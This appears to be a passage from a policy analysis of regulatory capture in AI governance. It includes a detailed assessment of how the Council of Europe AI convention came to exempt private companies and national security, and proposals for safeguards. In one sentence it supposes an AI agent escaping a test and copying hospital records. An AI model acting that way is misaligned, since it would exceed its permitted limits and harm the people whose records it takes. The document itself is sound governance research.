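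A business comment of average length cited about four sources. At the same length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, government bodies and civil society groups more than twice as many, and universities 2.4 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. Other groups also cited their own work. Of the 38 commenters who made 55% of all self-citations, only 10 were businesses.

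This is decent evidence against one version of information capture, but comparing comments of equal length removes much of the effect of volume, which was what worried Wagner. In the data, a comment twice as long cites about 2.4 times as many sources, so a company that writes twice as much as a university will typically cite about as many sources as the university does. Citation counts also miss information that only a developer has. A company that describes its own unpublished test results may cite nothing, even though officials may have no other source for those results.

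Tran and colleagues could not test influence, because many of the proposals have not become rules. They cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court. An official document that quotes a company is therefore weak evidence that the company got its way.

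### Safety research as an argument against rules

The agenda-setting that worried most of Wei and colleagues' experts can happen through safety research. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety techniques to steer governments towards voluntary standards. They build on law professor Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that programmers can design software to reduce the burden of the law, as file-sharing networks did with copyright.

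Yew and Judge's main example is the evaluation of models for dangerous capabilities. Companies describe evaluations as rigorous when they explain their own voluntary frameworks, and as immature when governments consider binding rules. In a 2024 letter to California about a safety bill, SB 1047, Amodei called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023 and asked it to help develop better evaluations. Yew and Judge argue that the research that follows makes the voluntary frameworks look more credible, so the binding rule seems less necessary.

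A test may catch some dangers and still be too unreliable for a law to depend on, so both descriptions can be true. Yew and Judge show how companies could use safety techniques against regulation, but they don't measure how often companies do so or claim that the techniques fail to protect people. One way to test whether a company is doing this is to ask which evaluation results would be good enough to support a binding duty, then compare its answer with what it says once the results exist. OpenAI called for mandatory regulation in September 2026, which is some evidence that companies saying "too early" don't always mean "never".

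Their best example of a company getting what it wanted does not by itself show that the company caused the outcome. In 2021 Google asked the EU to make clear that the AI Act did not cover open-source software. The final act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. But open-source groups such as Creative Commons also wanted lighter rules, and some officials may have wanted lighter rules to help European developers. An assessor would have to find out who first proposed the exemption in the Parliament or the Council, what reason they gave, and whether they had changed their minds.

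### Where the methods disagree

The studies disagree most clearly about lobbying. Advocacy came up in 13 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, but Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in only 3% of their Reuters articles, compared with 40% of the articles that researchers had collected themselves. The low Reuters figure more likely reflects what journalists can see than a decline in lobbying, because the two studies cover overlapping periods. Journalists seldom see private meetings, but they can easily report an executive's speech about red tape. Coded news therefore records public arguments well but misses many private ones.

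Hardly any of the experts interviewed thought information overload was important, and in the documents, businesses did not cite more sources than other commenters. These findings agree, but they cover only what people file openly and leave out the informal contacts that Wagner studied.

The studies differ more in their overall judgements. Wei and colleagues caution against saying that American AI policy has already been captured, while Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Some of this difference may be because policy changed between the two studies and Birhane and colleagues also cover Britain and the EU, but much of it probably comes from definitions. Wei and colleagues count a case as capture only if industry influence results in a policy that harms the public interest. Birhane and colleagues count the mechanisms of capture whether or not any policy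 changed.

None of these four works examines how an international AI body wrote a rule. Wei and colleagues warn that capture in international institutions may take very different forms from capture in the United States. Birhane and colleagues coded Reuters articles from the months around three AI summits but did not trace the wording of any declaration. Tran and colleagues' method needs a public file of comments, and none of the five AI bodies scored for openness publishes both its drafts and the comments on them.

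The research on Basel II and Basel III is a better model, because Young used archives and Haselmann and colleagues used leaked records that show some of what happened in private. To test whether companies changed a clause in a summit declaration, an assessor would need the successive drafts, the instructions that governments gave their delegates, and the dates of meetings with developers. Governments will keep most of these records confidential for years. Until they are released, an assessor can often show that companies wanted a clause weakened and had the access to ask for it, but not whether they caused the outcome.

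## A worked assessment of the Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a good case for a full assessment because it is the only binding AI treaty and the committee that negotiated it published several drafts. Outsiders can therefore follow a clause from one version to the next, which is rarely possible with a summit declaration. Two clauses have attracted most of the suspicion. One lets each party (a state or organisation that has ratified) choose how to deal with private companies, and the other lets parties exempt activities that protect national security.

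### The benchmark

In 2022 the Council's Committee of Ministers gave the drafting to a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence. It asked for a framework convention that could include "a binding legal instrument of a transversal character", according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). "Transversal" means cutting across sectors, which suggests companies as well as public bodies. But the mandate does not mention companies, and the Committee of Ministers also asked for a text "conducive to innovation".

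The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments, was clearer. In its opinion on the draft, it wrote that it had always thought private actors should fall within the treaty's scope, and it cited a resolution from 2020. The resolution predates the first draft by two years, so nobody can have chosen this benchmark to fit the outcome.

A reasonable benchmark is therefore that the convention should require parties to apply its principles to companies as well as public bodies, and let them depart from those principles for national security only as far as human rights law already allows. A critic could reply that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members and so protected fewer people, a trade-off the negotiators also faced.

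### What changed between drafts

The committee's chair wrote the first version, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022), a restricted document that the campaign group Statewatch has put online. It would have covered AI systems throughout their lifecycle, whether public or private bodies were responsible, and banned some practices outright, including public authorities' use of biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions. In January 2023, the chair and the Council's secretariat dropped the list of bans from the *Revised Zero Draft* (2023). July's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) still did not distinguish between public and private bodies. By December, the *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contained rival versions of the scope article.

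| Version | Private companies | National security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | In scope, with extra duties for public bodies | Not excluded, but a ground for restricting some procedural rights |
| January 2023 | In scope, with extra duties for public bodies | Not excluded |
| July 2023 | In scope, with no distinction | Not excluded, but parties may restrict the principles where existing law allows |
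| December 2023 | Three options, from full coverage to a softer, separate duty | Four options |
| Final text, 2024 | Each party chooses how to cover them | Parties need not apply the convention |

The early drafts are weaker evidence than they look, because they show what the chair hoped for, which governments may never have been close to accepting. The chair marked the July scope article with an asterisk to show that the committee had not yet discussed it.

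Under Article 3 of the final text, a party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in line with the convention's object and purpose. It declares whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or "by taking other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, these other measures need not include new legislation and can be voluntary. A government might therefore cite a code of conduct that developers wrote for themselves as such a measure.

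Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects "exemptions of most private sector activities" to limit the convention's effect. "Exemptions" is slightly too strong, because every party still has a binding duty. But a party that chooses other measures has so much freedom that it will be hard to show it has failed to meet that duty.

The national security clause also became looser in the final text. Three of the four options in December 2023 covered only "essential" national security interests, and the final text omits that word. The same three options excused security activities only "if" parties carried them out consistently with international law, whereas the final text excuses them "with the understanding that" parties do so. The exclusion applies to companies as well as agencies, so a developer that sells surveillance software to an intelligence service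 may benefit from it. The convention still covers ordinary policing.

The drafters copied the convention's exclusion for national defence from the Council of Europe's statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit. Regulatory capture is therefore not needed to explain the exclusion.

Another exclusion may matter more for frontier AI than either of the disputed clauses. The convention does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would presumably cover an agent that escapes from a test and copies hospital records. It is less clear whether it covers a powerful model that a developer uses only internally.

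### Who gained and who lost

The companies that gained most are in countries that choose other measures. They avoid a treaty-based duty to document their systems, to give affected people enough information to challenge a decision, and to assess risks to human rights. If an employer in such a country uses AI to reject a job applicant, the applicant may have a remedy under national law, but the convention's requirements for that remedy would be less detailed than if a ministry had rejected the application.

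Companies in the EU gained little, because the AI Act binds them anyway. Some may have lost, since competitors elsewhere escaped a similar duty. Governments also gained, because they kept their freedom over security work and avoided having to pass new laws for business.

Nobody seems to have estimated the money involved, and it may be modest. The convention's principles are general, and each party decides how to put them into practice, so even full coverage would not have required anything as specific as an audit before release.

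### How organised the opposition was

Measured against Woods and Mattli's three conditions, the opposition was strong:

- Information: by September 2023 the NGOs' own assembly at the Council had published a position on the security clause, CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023). It built its case on the European Convention on Human Rights, which already governs security work by the Council's members.
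- Organisation: the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) lobbied throughout the process, and Canadian groups and academics wrote to their own government, as CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs* reports. That was a sensible target, since Canada supported the American position.
- A shared demand: in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, a long list of organisations asked for the same two things, equal coverage of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemptions for national security and defence.

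They also had allies in official positions. PACE regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* reports that the EU's data protection supervisor called the text a "missed opportunity". But the opponents were specialists in digital rights without a large public following, and there is little sign that any government feared losing votes over the scope article.

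### Whether civil society was shut out

The Council says that 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers, while campaigners say that governments shut them out. Both claims are true because they refer to different meetings.

*EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (Euractiv, 2023) reports that in January 2023 the United States asked to move the drafting to closed meetings of potential signatories, and the other governments agreed. Observers could still attend the plenary sessions, but Euractiv expected only one more plenary before adoption, compared with four or five informal drafting meetings on the disputed points. The participating governments reportedly did not want their positions known.

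The evidence for this is good, though less varied than the number of articles suggests. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* relies on Euractiv for the American role. CAIDP, one of the groups affected, blames non-member states in general. The Council's account contradicts none of this. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* adds that civil society took part when the Council updated its privacy convention, so secrecy was not simply the organisation's habit. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, points out that when the committee finished in March 2024, it announced that it had a text before letting the public read it.

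However, Euractiv reports that the closed meetings excluded companies as well as NGOs. Both could still talk to their home governments, and the exclusion probably hurt NGOs more only because fewer governments were inclined to listen to them.

The process would score about six or seven out of twelve on the openness checklist, between the G7 scheme and the UN bodies. The committee published drafts, and any state can accept or reject the result. But the total doesn't reflect the worst flaw, which is that Article 3 was settled in closed meetings.

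Woods and Mattli's theory predicts capture with some concessions when a closed body faces organised opponents. The convention's final text fits this prediction, because companies got a softer regime and campaigners got a binding duty to address private-sector risks. But governments could have agreed the same text without any contact with companies, so the text alone does not show capture.

### Who drafted first, and who asked for the choice

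The chair, not companies, wrote the first draft. It included companies in its scope, but the chair's approach lost. This counts against an explanation based on early access, under which the opening text would favour the industry and then survive. The convention is closer to the cases in which Basel regulators wrote an early proposal and a later coalition overturned it.

The coalition consisted of governments. Euractiv reports that the United States had tried to narrow the treaty from "day one", with support from Britain, Canada and Israel. In late May or early June 2023, the United States proposed that the convention cover only a state's own use of AI, and AI used on its behalf, unless the state opted in to wider coverage. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that by January 2024 Japan had joined the group, and its members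 were threatening not to sign a treaty that bound companies. The European Commission opposed them and wanted companies covered by default.

The final text lies between the two positions. The Americans won a separate regime for companies and a free choice of method, but not a default of no obligation.

The EU's position was also partly self-interested. Its companies were about to come under the AI Act, so a treaty that covered companies everywhere would have cost them almost nothing and put similar duties on their competitors. Strictly regulated banks had the same reason to lobby the Basel Committee.

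### Did companies cause it?

The one clear piece of evidence that industry lobbied is a letter to the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, from three American trade groups, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), Chamber of Progress and Developers Alliance. They asked him not to support binding requirements on the private sector, arguing that giving regulatory authority to an unelected European body could weaken American leadership in AI. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* reports the letter, but its headline reverses the groups' position.

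The letter shows that part of the industry wanted this outcome and acted to get it. It cannot be the source of the American position, because the groups wrote it in reply to a CAIDP letter opposing the carve-out, which must already have been under discussion. It might have made the United States hold its position more firmly in the last months. But if the letter was decisive, it is odd that the United States then signed a treaty with a binding, if soft, duty to address private-sector risks.

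No letter from an individual frontier developer about the convention seems to have become public, though companies may have lobbied earlier and in private. Business did have observer seats, through the International Chamber of Commerce and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies founded. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists both.

The main alternative is that the American government wanted a narrow treaty for its own reasons, and there is a good deal to support it:

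- The rights in the US Constitution mostly restrain the government, not private companies, and Congress had passed no general law on AI or privacy. Full coverage would probably have required one, and no administration could promise that.
- The position goes back to the start of the talks in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI regulation an urgent matter for developers.
- The same administration was willing to bind developers at home. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.
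- Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan took the same side, although their AI industries were much smaller. That fits a preference shared among allies at least as well as it fits lobbying.

None of these points is conclusive. Software companies were lobbying on privacy law long before 2022, so they may have helped to create the legal gap that American negotiators later cited. If so, they influenced the treaty indirectly, by lobbying Congress years earlier.

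The Council had its own reason to accept the American terms: it wanted as many countries as possible to join. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* traces this aim back to the drafting committee. An anonymous source told Euractiv that the Council also hoped Washington would pay for outreach on the treaty, as it did for the Council's cybercrime convention. This is thin evidence, but it suggests a possible influence on the secretariat that involves no company.

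The security exclusion is even harder to attribute to industry. EU Monitor reproduces the EU's reasoning that the AI Act has a similar exclusion and that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. Governments on both sides of the argument about companies therefore wanted security left out. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* blames the broad security exceptions on the Commission's effort to align the treaty with the AI Act.

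In early October 2026 the Council signed a cooperation agreement on AI with Microsoft (Daws, 2026, *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*). The agreement came more than two years after the committee finished the text, so it is not evidence about the drafting. It may matter when the Conference of the Parties starts to monitor how governments deal with companies, and an assessor should then find out whether Microsoft pays for any of that work.

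### Signatures, ratifications and choices so far

The latest record in the Dutch Treaty Database, from 23 October 2026, lists 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe members, five other states and the EU. Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania signed in 2026. No EU member state has signed separately, since the EU's ratification applies across its territory. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The EU was still the only party to have ratified the convention, so it was not in force.

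Only three signatories had declared how they would treat private companies:

| Signatory | Choice | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | Apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies | On signing, September 2024 |
| Ukraine | Other appropriate measures | On signing, May 2025 |
| EU | Apply them to companies, through the AI Act | On ratifying, May 2026 |

The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan had declared nothing, and they do not have to until they ratify, so nobody can yet tell how many companies the softer regime will cover. Even the EU's choice will have less effect at first than it seems, because most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

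### The verdict

| Part of the test | Finding | Confidence | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | Companies should be covered like public bodies | Fairly high | Ministers' records showing that "transversal" was never meant to include companies |
| Shift on companies | The text falls short of the benchmark, in the direction trade groups wanted | High | Declarations by the United States and its allies that apply the convention to companies in full |
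| Shift on security | The text falls short, but there is little sign that industry asked for it | High on the first point, moderate on the second | Letters from companies that sell to security agencies |
| Intent and action | Trade groups wanted a narrow treaty and lobbied Washington for it | High | Proof that the groups never sent the letter, which is very unlikely |
| Effect of the lobbying | Not shown. The governments' own preferences explain most of the outcome | Moderate | The American delegation's first instructions, from 2022 |

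The present evidence does not justify calling this convention captured. If better evidence did establish capture, it would be weak capture, for two reasons. The convention lets parties give people wider protection than it requires, so a lax text does not override stricter national law. Its duty on private-sector risks, though soft, is also more than most signatories had before.

The American instructions matter most. If officials wrote in 2022, before hearing from the industry, that the treaty should cover only public bodies because Congress would not legislate, the capture explanation for Article 3 would be nearly ruled out. If an earlier version of the instructions supported full coverage and officials reversed it after meeting technology companies, the verdict on effect would be overturned. Someone could request the file under the American freedom of information law, though the State Department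 often withholds diplomatic records.

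## Choosing safeguards against capture

An assessor who finds a weakness can recommend a safeguard without proving that anyone exploited it. For example, the committee that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention could have published a summary of each closed drafting meeting, which would have been worth doing even if no company had influenced Article 3. Drastic remedies, such as abolishing a rule, need much better evidence.

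Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the last chapter of their book, compare capture to a chronic disease that is far from fatal but needs constant management. They think abolishing a regulation makes sense only when capture is strong. Suppose an AI testing rule brings the public $10 billion of benefits a year and costs $4 billion. If companies' influence removes $3 billion of the benefits, the rule still has a net benefit of $3 billion, which would be lost if it were abolished. If their influence removes $7 billion, the rule does $1 billion of net harm. Even then, governments can replace the rule or its regulator. The US Interior Department replaced its offshore drilling agency after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and France replaced its medicines regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator.

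Some of the evidence that prevention works comes from comparing agencies. In the same book, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar found that three American public-health agencies, which had built up their own scientific expertise, were far more independent of industry than the bureau that regulates gun dealers. Such a comparison can't isolate the effect of one safeguard, and Moss and Carpenter accept that research on prevention is at an early stage.

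### Paying for a public voice

When the people harmed are poorly organised, a rule-making body can pay someone to argue for them. Many utility regulators have standing panels of consumer representatives, and so did Britain's former financial regulator. Daniel Schwarcz, who studied such programmes in American insurance regulation, found that they work better when the representatives share a clear focus and have both expertise and public legitimacy.

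Pagliari notes that small budgets and a position inside the regulator limit what these panels can do. Christine Farnish, a consumer advocate who contributed to his book, also wants independent outside groups, because they can set their own agenda and criticise the regulator in public. She proposes letting designated groups file complaints that the regulator must answer by a deadline. The G7 could easily add such a procedure to its reporting scheme, which has no way to handle complaints.

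In 1991 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger version, which they called tripartism because a public-interest group becomes the third party beside the regulator and the company. The group gets

- all the information that the regulator has;
- a seat when the regulator negotiates with the company;
- the same power as the regulator to take the company to court.

Suppose a developer persuades an AI institute to leave a failed test out of its report. If only those two know about the test, nobody will object. Tripartism gives a public interest group a seat in the process, so the developer has to win over that group too. Other groups can compete for the seat if that one becomes too friendly with the developer.

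Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups a role in regulation. They preferred this to limiting officials' discretion or rotating staff, because those remedies also discourage useful cooperation between regulators and companies. They thought some capture was desirable. For example, an inspector might overlook a trivial breach while a company fixes a serious one.

Their case was purely theoretical. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) also gave advocacy groups a hearing at which they could challenge a regulator who sided with industry. The benefit depended partly on how well the groups could watch the regulator. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrated the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and questions whether their proposals would serve the general welfare.

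That objection has some force in AI, where a few donors fund many safety groups. A group that depends on a developer's early investors should not hold the seat when the body discusses that developer. An international body could grant the first two powers under its own rules, with security checks for people who see dangerous test results, but only states could grant the third.

Outside campaigns may be necessary where companies have so much influence that officials won't accept safeguards. Birhane and colleagues give the example of activists who in 2021 pressed the US government to change its position on waiving patent rules for COVID-19 products. This is encouraging for AI because a government went against the wishes of companies based in its own country. But Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries have often fallen short of their aims.

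### Publishing contacts, drafts and reasons

A closed body can publish each draft, the reason for each change, and a list of whom its officials met. An entry might read: "In clause 7, 'shall' became 'should'. Two delegations and a trade association asked for this because no institute can run the test yet." Anyone could ask the institutes whether they can run the test. With such a record, an assessor would need far fewer leaked documents to find out whether companies caused a change.

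Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence. One thought disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. Another said two American disclosure laws, on lobbyists and on agents of foreign governments, work because officials enforce them strictly. Pagliari adds that companies may tell regulators less if competitors can read it. Published drafts also need readers outside the industry, so a body that publishes more should pay for public advocates too.

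Publicity has worked best when it gave journalists a story. After the national media covered the buried waste at Love Canal, the US Congress created the Superfund programme in 1980 to clean up toxic waste, despite the chemical industry's vehement objections. American mine-safety regulators have been more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. Publishing a list of meetings rarely has that effect, though it can help a reporter who is already investigating.

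Birhane and colleagues draw on tobacco control to suggest binding rules for contacts between governments and industry. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty obliges its parties to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's interests, and its guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary. Officials who regulate AI need more contact than that to learn about unreleased models, but they could still send two officials to every meeting, publish a note of it within a week and refuse private dinners.

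### Paying for independent expertise

Public testing teams, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, reduce officials' dependence on developers only if they have enough staff. Before the Royal Bank of Scotland failed in 2008, it operated in more than 50 countries and had 226,400 employees. When the crisis began, the British regulator's team supervising the bank had four and a half members. After investigating, the regulator concluded that this was far too few.

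A regulator's independence also depends on who funds it. A government can cut the budget of a regulator it dislikes, while a regulator that lives on industry fees may feel obliged to the companies that pay them. David Currie, a former communications regulator, suggests in Pagliari's book that industry should pay while government oversees the amount. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI evaluators, in which all participating laboratories would pay into a fund run by an independent body, so that no laboratory paid its own evaluators directly. This could start by contract, without a new law. The laboratories might still jointly threaten to stop paying, so the contract should fix their contributions for several years.

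Evaluators need more than separate funding to be independent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) requires at a minimum that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and accept no payment that depends on the result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that the law require companies to share information and let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. Without that option, a developer could withhold its worst test results and pass because the evaluators had found nothing wrong.

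Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before they join a company they regulated, are a common response to the revolving door between regulators and industry. The evidence that this movement makes regulators lenient is mixed. According to Pagliari, some researchers argue that the officials industry is most likely to hire are often the tougher ones, perhaps because toughness shows skill. Cooling-off periods also make recruitment harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends cooling-off periods and public registers of conflicts of interest, but notes that there are few experts and that many of them hold shares in AI companies.

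Suppose 200 people in the world can design a certain test. If 120 of them hold shares in a developer and 40 of the others left one within the past two years, a ban on both groups leaves only 40 for all the institutes to share. A more practical rule would make experts sell their shares or stay out of decisions about that developer, and reserve the longest waiting periods for senior officials.

Staff rotation has a similar drawback. If evaluators need three months to learn a developer's systems and move every year, they spend a quarter of their time learning, compared with a twelfth if they move every three years.

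### Consulting others before the first draft

One European expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that the very early stage may matter most, because it determines what a law looks like. A rule-making body could therefore start by sending everyone a short paper of questions on the same day, and wait for the answers before anybody proposes wording. It could also ask a group outside the industry to write a rival draft.

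Officials from places that a rule will affect are useful at this stage. In her study of American transport rules, Yackee suggested that comments from state and local officials might counterbalance those from business. The equivalents for AI would include health ministries, data protection authorities and the governments of countries without their own AI developers.

Groups other than companies need to stay involved until the rules are final. The EU consulted widely on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, yet Birhane and colleagues say the text became weaker at each stage until its human-rights protections were optional. Companies may not have caused all of those changes, but groups that had commented only at the start could hardly have resisted them.

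Wei and colleagues warn that consultation can also slow policy down while AI develops quickly. A six-week limit on the first round of consultation would be a reasonable compromise. Many of their interviewees thought targeted remedies could do little about cultural capture. James Kwak, who described this form of capture, suggests appointing an official as a "devil's advocate" to argue against each proposal, which would take very few resources.

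### Checking home governments

If a body of 40 states works by consensus, one developer's home government can block any decision. If decisions need a two-thirds majority, it takes 14 states to block one, so two home governments would need 12 allies. But a majority can't make an outvoted government regulate its own companies. Majority voting is therefore better suited to agendas, reports and decisions to publish than to duties on developers.

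Independent review can put some pressure on a government that wins such a vote or ignores one. After the financial crisis, the G20 countries agreed to periodic reviews by other members of the Financial Stability Board, which is not based on a treaty. Foreign regulators have a good reason to expose leniency that gives another country's firms an advantage. Earlier reviews by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank are a less encouraging precedent, because individual countries could block publication and the reviewers had little power to challenge the most important members. Governments that accept reviews of their AI oversight should therefore agree to publication before anyone writes the first report.

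Jane Diplock, who once chaired the executive committee of the international organisation of securities regulators, proposes a board of experts with no current regulatory role to judge whether international standards serve the public interest. Critics in Pagliari's book ask who would pay for such bodies, and whether a few supposedly disinterested experts can settle what the public interest is. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that an office that reviews rules in many fields is harder to capture than a single-industry regulator. An international reviewer that also covered, say, medicines and aviation would depend less on AI companies, though it would know less about AI.

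### Dividing powers between several bodies

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) argues that splitting information between regulators can make capture harder. In its model, regulators may collude with the company they supervise, and a regulator who knows everything can charge the company more for silence than one who knows only part.

For example, suppose a developer has two secrets, a cheap safeguard and a failed test. Hiding both is worth $300 million to the developer, and hiding only one is worth $100 million. One regulator who knows both secrets could ask for favours that cost the developer up to $300 million. If two regulators each know one secret, neither knows what the other will report, so each can safely ask for only $100 million, the value of hiding one secret when the other is revealed. If a dollar of favours is worth 20 cents to an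 official, the public could outbid the developer with about $40 million in rewards instead of $60 million.

These numbers are invented, and the result holds only under certain conditions. If the two regulators can coordinate, they act as one regulator again. If each gambles that the other will stay silent, they can ask for more. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, found that a company profits less from its hidden information under two regulators than under one, but that resources are also used less efficiently.

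The existing AI bodies are divided by membership and subject, not by the information they receive. A separation in Laffont and Martimort's sense would give one body the test results, another the incident reports, and a third the job of proposing rules, and each would publish on its own authority. A developer that hid a failed test from the first body would risk exposure if the second received a report of an accident.

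The political scientist Nolan McCarty gives a reason to be cautious about dividing authority among several regulators. In complex industries the main problem may be that regulators lack expertise, and dividing them makes each one weaker. If only 60 people can test frontier models and three bodies hire 20 each, none may be able to run a full evaluation, and all three will ask the developers for help. Developers would also have to fill in three sets of forms, perhaps with different definitions of an incident.

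American banking shows both effects. Lawrence Baxter, a law professor who has also worked in banking, describes public clashes between US regulators over how banks report reserves for bad loans and what counts as capital, so the regulators did check each other. But divided supervision did not prevent the 2008 crisis, and two of these regulators had overridden state mortgage laws that restrained the banks they supervised.

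For AI, it is probably best to have one body measure risks and another decide what to do about them. Most of the scarce experts could stay together in the measuring body, and a small second team could repeat a random sample of its tests.

### The case against insulating officials

Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, uses a formal model to argue that a government worried about capture is generally wrong to choose officials who have no sympathy for industry and keep them away from it. In the model, some of a company's efforts to influence an official, such as favours, only move the official towards the industry, while others also produce information that makes the rule better. If nothing a company does can move the official, it has less reason to produce that information.

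This simplified example, with invented numbers, is about how many days of testing a rule should require. Each rule misses the right number, sometimes requiring too many days and sometimes too few. Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight.

| Official | Average lean | Miss around that average | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral, insulated from companies | None | 5 days either way | 25 |
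| Neutral, influenced through information | 4 days too lax | 2 days either way | 20 |
| Starts 4 days too strict, influenced through information | None | 2 days either way | 4 |
| Starts 4 days too strict, but companies stay away | 4 days too strict | 5 days either way | 41 |

The third official is the best because the companies' influence brings that official's rule to the right level on average, and their data reduces the error. Tai concludes that the government should prefer an official whom companies can influence by improving the rule, but who starts out more opposed to them than the government is.

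In the last row, which is an addition to Tai's argument, developers decide they can't persuade a strict official and take their evidence to a friendlier forum, so the rule ends up worse than the one an insulated official would write. The government also has to guess how far companies will shift the official's position. Tai illustrates the model with two rule-makings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but two cases can't establish how often the model holds.

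For AI panels, the model supports letting company staff in as witnesses and technical advisers, but they should not choose the chair, write the conclusions or vote on them. The chair should have a record of scepticism towards developers, and also of changing their mind when shown good evidence. Companies should earn attention with data that panel members can check, under confidentiality if necessary. The rules should block jobs, trips and other favours that carry no information.

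A full-time employee on loan from a developer is a harder case because they may know more than anyone else in the room but will go back to the company afterwards. A panel could ask them to explain how a test works, but exclude them when it decides whether their employer's model has passed.

### What a body can adopt without a treaty

The two AI studies that make recommendations suggest many of the same safeguards. Wei and colleagues' proposals, which they call preliminary, concern the United States, so an international body would have to adapt them. Birhane and colleagues mostly borrow from other industries, drawing partly on a 2017 OECD report that recommends involving diverse groups, opening up information, establishing outside control and adopting codes of conduct.

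| Weakness | Safeguard | Recommended for AI by | Possible without a treaty? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak demand | Paid public advocates with a seat | Wei and colleagues, in part | Yes, if members pay |
| Weak demand | Power for public-interest groups to sue | Neither | No, it needs national law |
| Closed body | Published contacts, drafts and reasons | Both, in general terms | Yes |
| Closed body | Binding rules on contacts with companies | Birhane and colleagues | Yes for the body's staff, but delegates follow national rules |
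| Dependence on expertise | Public testing staff | Wei and colleagues | Yes, members can lend staff and money |
| Dependence on expertise | Pooled funding for evaluators | Wei and colleagues, as independent funding | Yes, by contract |
| Dependence on expertise | Compulsory reporting by developers | Wei and colleagues | No, only states can compel them |
| Dependence on expertise | Cooling-off periods | Wei and colleagues | Yes, in staff contracts |
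| Dependence on expertise | Declarations of interest | Birhane and colleagues | Yes |
| Early entry by industry | Consultation before the first draft | Wei and colleagues | Yes |
| Home-government bias | Majority votes on reports and agendas | Neither | Yes, if members accept the voting rule |
| Home-government bias | Independent review | Both, in general terms | Yes, if members accept publication in advance |

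Most of these safeguards need only a decision by the members, but the members include the governments and officials whom the safeguards would constrain. An assessor should therefore start with the body's weakest point and ask for the least demanding safeguard that would fix it. For the G7 scheme, this would be an independent check of a few randomly chosen company reports each year. For the US–China dialogue, which has almost no public procedure, each government could begin by naming the companies it consulted before a round of talks.
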